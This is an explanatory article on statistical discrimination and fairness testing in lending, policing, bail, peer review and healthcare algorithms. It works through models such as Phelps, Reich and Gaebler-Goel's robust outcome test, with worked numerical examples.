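| Do employers accept unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a skilled job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a skilled job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Suppose training is worth $8,000 to people in group A but only $4,000 to people in group B. If 70% of each group can train for less than $8,000 and 20% for less than $4,000, then 70% of group A and 20% of group B will train, and employers' expectations about both groups will prove correct. An employer that accepted unclear results from group B on its own would lose money. Fang and Moro note that workers and firms would both be better off if more of group B trained, but neither side can bring that about alone.

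Data from this labour market would accurately record that 70% of one group and 20% of the other are skilled. A model trained on the data could pass every test of accuracy, although the difference exists only because employers judged people by their group. If employers then use the model to refuse the same people, the next generation in group B has the same reason not to train, and the difference can persist. This process is one form of what researchers call systemic discrimination.

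It is harder to show that a particular real gap arose in this way, and an accurate base rate does not show what caused the gap. In a survey of economic theories of racial discrimination, Lang and Lehmann judged that models based on rational stereotypes had "little empirical content" at their current stage. They thought that models in which employers observe one group's productivity less well could explain the pattern and size of wage gaps, but not differences in employment.

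### Mistaken beliefs

Employers can also hold false beliefs about a group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers who overlook this possibility will mistake these beliefs for prejudice.

Return to the test with *g* = 0.5, and suppose that both groups really have a mean of 60. An employer rates a worker from B five points below a worker from A with the same score. A researcher who assumes that employers know the true averages will conclude that the whole gap reflects dislike. But an employer who wrongly believes that group B's mean is 50 would produce the same gap with no dislike at all. So would one who believes it is 55 and marks the worker down another 2.5 points out of dislike. Any combination fits the data if

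penalty from dislike + 0.5 × (60 − believed mean of B) = 5.

Bohren and colleagues call such a set of combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Data on decisions alone can't show which combination on the curve describes a given employer.

The researchers examined three ways to tell whether discrimination comes from a false belief about a group or from dislike of it. One is to vary how much information evaluators get about each person. In the example, raising the test's reliability to 0.9 would cut a gap caused by the false belief from 5 points to 1, while a gap caused by dislike would stay at 5. The researchers also measured evaluators' beliefs, which can be compared with how the groups perform. Finally, they gave evaluators accurate information. If an evaluator then stops discriminating, the false belief probably came from ignorance. If the discrimination continues, the evaluator may have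 had a motive for holding the belief.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs about groups. Aigner and Cain had noted in 1977 that a mistaken belief has the same effect in their equations as a taste for discrimination, but they dismissed it as an explanation because employers who misjudge workers should lose out to competitors. That reasoning depends on employers seeing their mistakes, but an employer who rarely hires from a group learns little about how its members would have performed.

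The economist William Spriggs objected to the concept of statistical discrimination. According to Quartz, he saw it as an example of racism in economic theory because it allows that bigoted beliefs can come from observing real differences between groups. The work on inaccurate beliefs gives his objection some support, since a belief can be called statistical and still be false. A predictive model whose labels are accurate records of performance need not inherit an employer's false belief, but one whose labels are the employer's past ratings probably will.

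### When the average is true: *Manhart*

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a pension plan that relied on an undisputed group average. The city's Department of Water and Power paid retired employees a monthly pension for life. Women live longer than men on average, so women's pensions cost more on average. The department required women to contribute 14.84% more than men from their wages, which left them with less take-home pay for the same work.

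The Court held that this violated Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. It accepted that women live longer on average, but many women do not outlive the average man, and they had still paid more. Title VII protects individuals, so a true statement about a group did not justify charging a person more because of her sex. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance premiums in *Test-Achats* (2011).

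The department had in effect set *g* at 0 in Phelps's formula. It knew almost nothing about how long any one employee would live, so it assigned each one the average lifespan for their sex. These estimates were rational and accurate on average for each sex, but using them was disparate treatment.

Under *Manhart*, a difference in base rates can explain why a single standard produces unequal results, but it does not entitle a decision-maker to add group membership to the standard. The Court also addressed the complaint that if everyone paid the same contributions, men as a group would receive less in return because they die sooner. It replied that any neutral practice will affect some group more than another, and that it had never held that such effects always amount to discrimination.

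### Models that never see the group

Even when a firm removes group membership from its data, a model can pull its predictions for equally able people towards different group averages, as Reich (2021) shows in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*.

Suppose a lender scores applicants using their income, debts and assets. Reich assumes that these predictors fully account for the difference in average repayment ability between two groups. A given score is then right on average in both groups, so telling the lender an applicant's group would not improve the estimate. But ability also has a part that the predictors don't capture, such as careful budgeting. For applicants from group *G* whose true ability is *a*, the average score is

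(1 − *γ*) × mean of *G* + *γ* × *a*,

where *γ* is the share of the variation in ability within the group that the score captures. With *γ* = 0.5 in both groups and means of 60 and 50, people with a true ability of 70 get average scores of 65 in group A and 60 in group B. These are the same figures as in Phelps's case, although this lender never sees the group.

The model's score leaves out strengths that its predictors don't measure. A person from group B with an ability of 70 typically has finances that indicate 60 and unmeasured strengths that add another 10. A person from group A with the same ability typically has finances that indicate 65 and unmeasured strengths that add 5. In Phelps's model, the employer uses the group average to interpret a score. In Reich's, the group average enters through the predictors used to build the score, so hiding the applicant's group doesn't change the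 result.

Reich found the pattern in an American household survey. A model used total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school reported paying, compared with 89% of the rest. Among people who paid, the model was less likely to approve those with less education at every threshold.

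There are two ways to close this gap. Reich proves that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, good payers from the group with the lower base rate can be approved as often as good payers from the other group only if their group is over-represented among approvals or the model classifies its members more accurately. The usual way to over-represent a group is to lower its approval threshold. Reich prefers to improve accuracy by collecting more data about the group that the model classifies poorly, an approach she calls "affirmative information."

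In her simulation, the lender used a much richer set of survey answers for less-educated applicants. Borrowers repaid a larger share of loans than when the lender instead lowered its threshold for that group. Once the lender had adjusted its thresholds to maximise profit, the extra data also helped more good payers from that group, unless the lender was very lenient to begin with. The other group was barely affected. But data cost money, and the additional answers covered sensitive matters such as food security and family structure. Collecting them from only one group would also treat people differently by group, which could raise its own legal problem if the groups were races or sexes.

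### Can representative data produce disparate impact?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that a model trained on a perfectly representative sample can still have a disparate impact. They distinguish bias in a sample from inequality in the society it describes. Adding records can correct a biased sample, but it only describes the inequality more precisely. Reich's model and the arithmetic of a single threshold both support this part of the argument. Whether the impact is lawful would still depend on whether the decision-maker can justify it.

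The article's explanation of the cause is less convincing. It compares COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica investigated, to an employer who can't see workers' skill and marks down members of a group with fewer educational credentials. That employer is Phelps's case, in which the estimates are right on average. But the article's main complaint about COMPAS is that it treats rearrest as a measure of reoffending, when police arrest Black people more readily. If so, the estimates of reoffending are wrong on average. More information about each person would help the employer, but a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would still misstate who reoffends. The article also says disparate impact doctrine addresses statistical discrimination, but an employer who openly uses group membership commits disparate treatment, as *Manhart* shows.

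The article's statistical evidence also has weaknesses. Using methods designed to isolate the effect of race, the researchers estimate that Black people received COMPAS scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. This estimate measures the effect of race only if the comparison accounts for everything else that affects the score. The researchers say they control for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no measure of it, and COMPAS scores depend partly on prior arrests.

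Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model amplifies bias in its training data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data, and 2.7 times in the model's predictions. The model was trained to reproduce COMPAS's own ratings, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model predicts crime. Part of the increase may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. For example, if 55% of one group and 45% of another had been rated high risk, a model that used only group membership and chose the likelier answer would rate everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second. The amplification would still matter to the people rated, but it wouldn't show that the model had a new basis for rating them high risk.

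Finally, the researchers required the model to rate both groups high risk equally often. They argue that the resulting loss of accuracy may not be a real drawback, because the model became less accurate only at predicting a biased measure. That could be true, but the adjusted model achieved equality by giving the same rating to 98% of Black people and 99% of everyone else. The article defines a "false positive" in two opposite ways. Under the definition in its conclusion, that rating was low risk, and the number of Black people wrongly given it rose from 107 to 250, out of 621. Some of those 250 may have been arrested for things that police would have overlooked in others. Equalising the ratings doesn't show how far arrests misstate offending, and without an estimate of that, we can't tell whether the adjustment corrected the bias or went too far.

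## How to tell a double standard from a difference between groups

A lender that applies one threshold to everyone and a lender that applies a stricter threshold to group B can have the same approval rates. An investigator with access to a fully automated system can look up the threshold. But outsiders usually see only the results, and many decisions also pass through a loan officer, judge or police officer who never wrote down a threshold. Researchers have therefore tried to infer thresholds from decisions and their outcomes.

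### Comparing decision rates

The benchmark test compares how often a decision-maker selects members of each group, usually after adjusting for relevant differences between them. The adjustment can reverse the result, as it did for graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at the departments separately. These are the six largest:

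| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two admitted men at a slightly higher rate. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates, about 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in.

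An adjusted comparison can still mislead if it leaves out something relevant. The women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong candidates, in which case they could have faced a stricter standard and still had an admission rate of 82%. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) give a lending example in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. If loan officers consider payment history, and it differs by race but is missing from the researcher's data, the analysis can suggest discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues think this problem affects most studies, because nobody can measure everything that matters to a decision.

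### Controlling for too much

Adding more controls creates the opposite danger, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. His example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement had little to do with how well people did the work. A study that controlled for diplomas would compare Black and White workers who both had one or both lacked one. The company's rule treated those workers alike, so the study could find no disparity even though the rule excluded far more Black workers.

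Controlling for a variable can also hide intentional discrimination. Under redlining, American lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find that lenders treated Black and White applicants from the same area alike, although lenders were using the area to exclude Black applicants. Similarly, the Berkeley adjustment would not reveal that a university kept places scarce in the subjects women preferred.

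It is often unclear whether a factor belongs in the comparison. A borrower's postcode, for example, may help predict risk but also be strongly associated with race. Including or excluding such factors can change the result. According to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, removing disputed controls from one analysis turned a statistically insignificant disparity for Hispanic people into a clearly significant one. Ayres suggests keeping such a factor but capping its influence at a level the decision-maker can justify. Jung and colleagues object that a specific cap is hard to choose and defend.

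One method first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then compares how often the decision-maker selects people from different groups who have the same estimated risk. A diploma or postcode then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome.

Jung and colleagues looked for a double standard in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for White people. Controlling for everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but it was substantially larger when the researchers compared people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. Differences in risk could not explain the gap, since an estimated 2.7%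 of the White people stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people.

The researchers also simulated officers who ignored race but relied on circumstances that poorly predicted who had a weapon. A comparison using every control found almost no racial gap, which is the correct result if the question is whether the officers used race. But among people with the same risk of having a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for White people. The choice of controls therefore depends partly on whether the complaint is about disparate treatment or disparate impact.

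This method needs detailed records, and its data on weapons come only from the people whom officers frisked. If officers noticed suspicious behaviour that they didn't record, the estimates will overstate how likely the people they let go were to carry weapons. Researchers can test how large such an error would have to be to change the result, but they cannot rule it out.

### Comparing outcomes

Gary Becker's outcome test compares how the selected people from each group turn out, so it doesn't require knowing what the decision-maker knew. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A, the borrowers it accepts from group B should repay more often than those it accepts from group A.

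A threshold applies to the weakest person accepted, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone accepted. Gaebler and Goel (2025) illustrate the problem in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* with an imaginary bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and those from the other 64% of the time. The outcome test suggests that the bank held the first group to a stricter standard, but the bank used the same threshold for both groups, and the first group had more applicants far above it.

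Economists call people close to the threshold marginal and those well past it infra-marginal. Infra-marginality is also why the three-band lender's borrowers repaid at different rates in the two groups, even though the lender used the same threshold for both.

Error rates have the same weakness, as the three-band lender example showed. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, go further than Hedden by rejecting Hellman's proposal to treat gaps in error rates as a reason to investigate. They argue that selection rates are easier for courts to understand, and that anyone worried about unjust differences in risk can examine those differences directly.

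### Finding the threshold

Several researchers have tried to recover the threshold itself. In 2001, the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd proposed a model of police searches in which the average search is as likely to find drugs as one that officers barely consider worthwhile. In their model, if officers learn that drivers of a certain kind of car often carry drugs, they search those cars more. The drivers respond by carrying drugs less often, until searching them is no more productive than searching others. If this adjustment is complete, everyone in a group whom officers might search is equally likely to carry drugs, so the group's average success rate reveals the threshold.

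The model depends on strong assumptions. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) note in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that critics say it requires rational drivers who know exactly how likely the police are to search them. The model also seems hard to apply to lending, where most applicants can't quickly change their chance of repaying in response to a bank's decisions.

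Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which estimates thresholds and the distribution of risk together. For each race in each police department, a researcher can observe how often officers search the drivers they stop and how often they find contraband when they search. But the researcher doesn't know the drivers' average risk, how widely their risk varies, or the threshold, and many combinations of these three would fit the same two rates.

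To narrow the possibilities, the researchers assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, and that its average and spread each combine one component for race with another for the department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, they then have 606 main unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

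| Drivers | Searched | Contraband found in searches | Estimated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

A lower threshold means officers search on weaker evidence. The outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers, since searches of them succeed less often than searches of White drivers. But the threshold test showed little difference between the thresholds for these two groups.

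In Raleigh, the two tests gave opposite results. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of White drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against White drivers. The threshold test estimated a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, which suggested bias against Black drivers. In the threshold test's model, more of the Black drivers were obvious cases, which raised the average success rate of their searches. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband, which supports this explanation.

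Gaebler and Goel warn that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model, including the curves it assumes. Researchers need to rerun the test many times to check this, which became easier when *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) introduced a version about a hundred times faster. A real difference in thresholds may also have a legitimate explanation. Officers might search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the North Carolina data didn't record what they suspected.

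David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang took another approach in a 2018 study of bail. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The additional people whom a lenient judge releases are marginal cases. Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each see 1,000 White and 1,000 Black defendants:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
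| Strict judge | releases 700, and 105 miss court | releases 600, and 120 miss court |
| Lenient judge | releases 800, and 135 miss court | releases 700, and 140 miss court |
| Difference | 100 more released, 30 more miss court | 100 more released, 20 more miss court |

Among the released defendants whom the judges came closest to detaining, 30% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants miss court. The judges are therefore accepting more risk from White defendants and holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. The ordinary outcome test suggests instead that the judges are too lenient with Black defendants, because it compares everyone released, and in that larger group 16% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants miss court.

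This method requires near-random assignment and records of who made each decision, but not an assumed curve. The simple subtraction also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. A bank that assigned applications randomly to loan officers could use the same method. With a single automated model, the bank couldn't make this comparison unless it changed the threshold.

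### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test is a simpler solution that combines the benchmark and outcome tests. It indicates discrimination against a group only if its members are both selected less often than members of another group and do better once selected. The calculation requires only each group's selection rate and the success rate of those selected, not data about individuals.

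In lending terms, let *R* be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows. The lender approves members of group A if *R* is at least *t*_A and members of group B if *R* is at least *t*_B. A double standard means that these thresholds differ. Let *f*_A(*r*) and *f*_B(*r*) describe how common each value of *R* is in the two groups. The test relies on the monotone likelihood ratio property, which says that

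*f*_B(*r*) / *f*_A(*r*) only ever falls, or only ever rises, as *r* increases.

In other words, group B's share of applicants changes in only one direction from the riskiest to the safest. The three-band lender's applicants meet this condition, since group B makes up 71% of the people in the 40% band, 50% in the 70% band and 29% in the 90% band.

When the condition holds, Gaebler and Goel prove that

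if Pr(approved | B) < Pr(approved | A)
and Pr(repays | approved, B) > Pr(repays | approved, A),
then *t*_B > *t*_A.

The proof uses two consequences of the condition. If both groups faced the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate would be approved at least as often as the other, and its approved members would repay at least as often. Now suppose group B does *not* face a higher threshold than group A, and consider the possible results of the two tests.

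- If B has the lower base rate, its approved members would repay no more often than A's under a common threshold. Lowering B's threshold would only add weaker applicants and reduce its repayment rate. The outcome test therefore can't point to discrimination against B.
- If B has the higher base rate, the lender would approve its members at least as often as A's under a common threshold. Lowering B's threshold would only add approvals. The benchmark test therefore can't point to discrimination against B.

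In either case, at least one test fails to indicate discrimination. If both do indicate it, B must face the higher threshold.

When the three-band lender uses one threshold for both groups, it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Of the approved borrowers, 82.5% repay in group A and 78% in group B. The two tests conflict, so the result is inconclusive. If the lender instead requires group B's applicants to be in the 90% band, it approves only 20% of group B, and 90% of those borrowers repay. Both tests then indicate discrimination against group B.

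An inconclusive result does not show that a lender treats the groups equally. Suppose the lender approves everyone in group A's middle band but turns away 100 of the 300 people in group B's, while approving all 200 in group B's top band. It approves 40% of group B, and 80% of those borrowers repay. That is still below group A's 82.5%, so the robust test detects nothing, although 100 people were refused loans because of their group. The lender would have to refuse more than 180 of the 300 before the test found discrimination. Gaebler and Goel confirm that when base rates are far apart, their test can definitively detect only the more severe double standards.

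### When both tests are wrong

The condition can fail when a decision-maker can distinguish strong candidates from weak ones much more easily in one group. For example, with a cutoff of 50, the employer whose test was noisier for group B hires 87% of group A and 94% of group B. The average ability of those hired is slightly higher in group A (62.2) than in group B (60.8). The robust test would indicate discrimination against group A, although the employer requires the same expected ability from everybody.

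In a preprint, Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a bank that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and 62% of the first group's borrowers repay, compared with 67% of the second's. Comparing either approval rates or repayment rates would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. The rates differ because the second group has more applicants who are very likely or very unlikely to repay. The bank therefore rejects a larger share of that group, but those it accepts are more likely to repay.

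Both tests can identify the wrong group as the victim of discrimination. In an example by Simoiu and colleagues, police search members of one group when the chance of contraband exceeds 30%, and members of a second group when it exceeds only 25%, so the double standard works against the second group. But the police search 71% of the first group and 64% of the second, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, so both tests suggest discrimination against the first group. The researchers consider this an ordinary situation. It could arise, for instance, if innocent members of one group expect the police to mistreat them. They may then act as nervously as people who are hiding something, which makes it harder for officers to tell them apart.

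How much this matters depends on how often real groups violate the condition. Gaebler and Goel checked data on applicants to an online lender, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by the police and law school applicants. The condition held approximately in all four cases. They then used their risk estimates to simulate decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the right group, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the decision-maker favoured. The risk estimates were approximate because the researchers lacked some of the information the decision-makers had.

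They also suggest that a large violation may itself be a warning sign. A lender might judge one group less accurately because it ignores information that would help that group's good applicants, as lenders did under redlining.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied their test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. Because being searched is a burden, it suggests discrimination when officers search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. It was inconclusive in nearly all the others.

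The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that officers in about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel doubt this result because it conflicts with a lot of earlier research on policing. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but the stronger reason is that infra-marginality can produce the same result without any bias against White people.

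The robust test doesn't measure the size of a double standard, but the search rates give some idea of how many people are affected. Grossman and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million stops from the same state records, leaving out searches in which officers had no real discretion. Officers searched 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the White people. PPIC's *Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops*, a think-tank report on almost 4 million stops in 2019, had earlier found similar rates of about 20% for Black people and 8% for White people.

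These raw gaps don't show how much of the difference comes from unequal thresholds. Grossman and colleagues therefore compared people with a similar estimated chance of carrying contraband, and found that officers still searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than White people. This result supports the robust test's findings using a method with different assumptions. The researchers don't regard their results as conclusive proof of illegal disparate impact by any particular agency.

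The California records were too incomplete for Gaebler and Goel to check the monotone likelihood ratio property directly, so they relied on it being approximately true in the data on pedestrian stops. Their test also covers only the decision to search, not whether officers had good reason to stop those people.

### Borderline papers

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, July 2026) used the same idea to examine who gets the benefit of the doubt when submitting papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper without being told who wrote it. When the scores are close to the cut-off, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides.

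Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same scores. This gap did not pass a stricter statistical check, but the 2.8-point gap in the 2026 submissions did. The gap was 3.4 points for papers that had appeared online before the decision, so an area chair could know who wrote them, and only 0.2 points for the rest.

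If area chairs demanded more from authors at less prestigious institutions, the papers they accepted from those authors should have done better later. The papers they rejected from those authors should have done better too, because a stricter standard would have rejected more good work. The researchers measured citations, originality and, for rejected papers, where they were eventually published. They ran 27 comparisons across institutions, countries and the inferred gender of authors, and none showed better results for a group that area chairs had accepted less often. Papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations.

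In the results by country, accepted papers from outside a set of rich Western democracies received more citations than others with the same scores. This would have counted as discrimination under the outcome test alone, but it did not under the combined test, because area chairs had accepted papers from outside that set at least as often as others.

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that finding no evidence of a higher bar "is not an exoneration." Prestige can attract citations to a paper regardless of its quality, which could conceal a higher bar for less prestigious authors. Area chairs may also have used an author's institution to guess a paper's quality, which would be statistical discrimination. If their guesses were accurate on average, marginal papers from both groups would do equally well afterwards, and an outcome test would not detect it. Anonymous review exists to prevent this kind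 of discrimination whether or not the guesses are accurate.

### Accurate stereotypes, false beliefs and wrong records

The same limitation applies to lending. In Gaebler and Goel's definition, the lender's estimate *R* may use the applicant's group. If members of group B repay less often, and a lender lowers its estimates for them for that reason but applies the same threshold to everyone, it has no double standard in the sense these tests measure. It may still be committing disparate treatment, as the employer in *Manhart* did by relying on women's longer average lifespan.

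A lender that underestimates group B's chance of repaying in effect holds that group to a higher standard. If it thinks group B applicants with an 80% chance of repaying have only a 70% chance, its 70% threshold is really an 80% threshold for them. Outcomes can reveal this, but they can't show whether the lender was mistaken or prejudiced.

The tests also depend on accurate outcome records. If the lender that approves only group B's top band, where 180 of 200 borrowers repay, wrongly records 20 of those 180 as defaulters, group B's recorded repayment rate falls from 90% to 80%. That is below group A's 82.5%, so the robust test no longer detects the double standard. Conversely, if the lender with one threshold wrongly recorded 40 of group A's 660 good payers as defaulters, group A's recorded repayment rate would be 77.5%, just below group B's 78%, and both tests would falsely indicate discrimination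 against group B.

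## When the recorded outcome misstates what happened

Wrong repayment records mislead outcome tests, and they also affect any model a lender trains on them, because the model learns to predict the recorded outcome instead of the actual one. Mistakes that are equally common in both groups mainly make the model less accurate. If they are more common in one group, which researchers call label bias, the data can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

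### Equal offending, unequal detection

Suppose an agency wants to predict which benefit claimants will break the rules. Two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 200 people in each group break the rules. Investigators catch half the offenders in group B but a quarter of those in group A, perhaps because they visit group B's neighbourhoods more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break the rules | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
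| Share of offenders caught | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded as offenders | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |

The agency trains a model on these records. If the only useful predictor is a person's address, which reveals their group, the model will score everyone in group A at 5% and everyone in group B at 10%. It rates group B as twice as risky, although the two groups offend equally often.

These scores are strictly calibrated when measured against the records, so they also satisfy base-rate tracking. An auditor who relies on the same records will find nothing wrong on either test.

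A more powerful model could pass every test that uses the records. Suppose it predicted recorded offences perfectly, flagging the 50 people in group A and the 100 in group B. Against those records, it would be calibrated and have no false positives or false negatives in either group, which the impossibility theorem allows when prediction is perfect. Yet it would flag half of group B's actual offenders and only a quarter of group A's.

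An imperfect model would usually have unequal error rates. The agency could then reply that Chouldechova's identity makes some gap unavoidable when base rates differ. Although the identity is correct, the agency would be applying it to incorrect base rates.

The same tests can also make a better model look biased. If the agency removed addresses and had no other useful information, the model would score everyone at 7.5%. That is too low for both groups, but the equal scores are correct because the groups are equally risky. Compared with the records, though, the score looks too high for group A and too low for group B, so an auditor might conclude that the model is biased in favour of group B.

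Analysts can't identify this mistake from the records, because a recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. A twofold gap in recorded rates could come from a difference in offending, in detection, or in both. The whole 5-point gap here belongs to the term for the choice of outcome in Kleinberg and colleagues' attribution equation.

### Health costs as a measure of illness

Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs, who then get extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year.

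The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

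The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care the next year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care cost $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem.

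Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so comparing selection rates would have wrongly suggested that the software favoured them. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose to 46.5%.

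The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, which a real model has to predict. So the researchers also trained three models that differed only in the label, and tested each on patients whose records were not used in training.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
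| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients, though it was worse at finding those with high costs.

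The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers accept that predicting cost is reasonable if the programme exists partly to save money, but cost is a biased label when a hospital uses it to judge who is sickest. A count of diagnosed conditions is imperfect too, since patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. If this left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers found.

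### Outcomes known only for the people selected

A lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can distort a model even when every recorded outcome is correct.

In the earlier example, people in the lender's bottom band have a 40% chance of repaying in both groups. Suppose its loan officers used to approve all 200 people in group A's bottom band, but interviewed all 500 in group B's and approved only the 100 who seemed most reliable, of whom 70 repaid. A model trained on these loans and on addresses that reveal the groups would score the bottom band at 40% in group A and 70% in group B. Group B's bottom-band applicants would look safer than they are because the officers had been stricter with them. Testing the model on held-back loans wouldn't expose the error, because those loans also went only to people the officers approved.

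Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) addresses it in New York City by relying on the near-random assignment of judges, as the 2018 bail study did. Because of this assignment, each judge sees similar defendants. If one judge released everyone, the share of her defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again would show the true rate of misconduct.

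No judge releases every defendant, but researchers can estimate how much misconduct there would be if one did. Suppose judges who release 60% of defendants see misconduct by 24% of those released. For judges who release 70%, 80% and 90%, the figures are 26%, 28% and 30%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 32%. Some New York judges release 85% or more, so the extrapolation is short, but it still depends on the trend holding.

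Arnold and colleagues did this separately for Black and White defendants, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. They also trained a model on charges and criminal histories, but not race, and set its threshold so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges had. They then used the same extrapolation to estimate how many defendants would both be released by the model and commit misconduct.

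| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the model would release them | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Share of those who would commit misconduct whom the model would release | 65% | 49% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Among defendants who would *not* commit misconduct, the racial gap in release rates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the model would release White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Ignoring the selective labels problem would have lowered this estimate by only 1.2 points.

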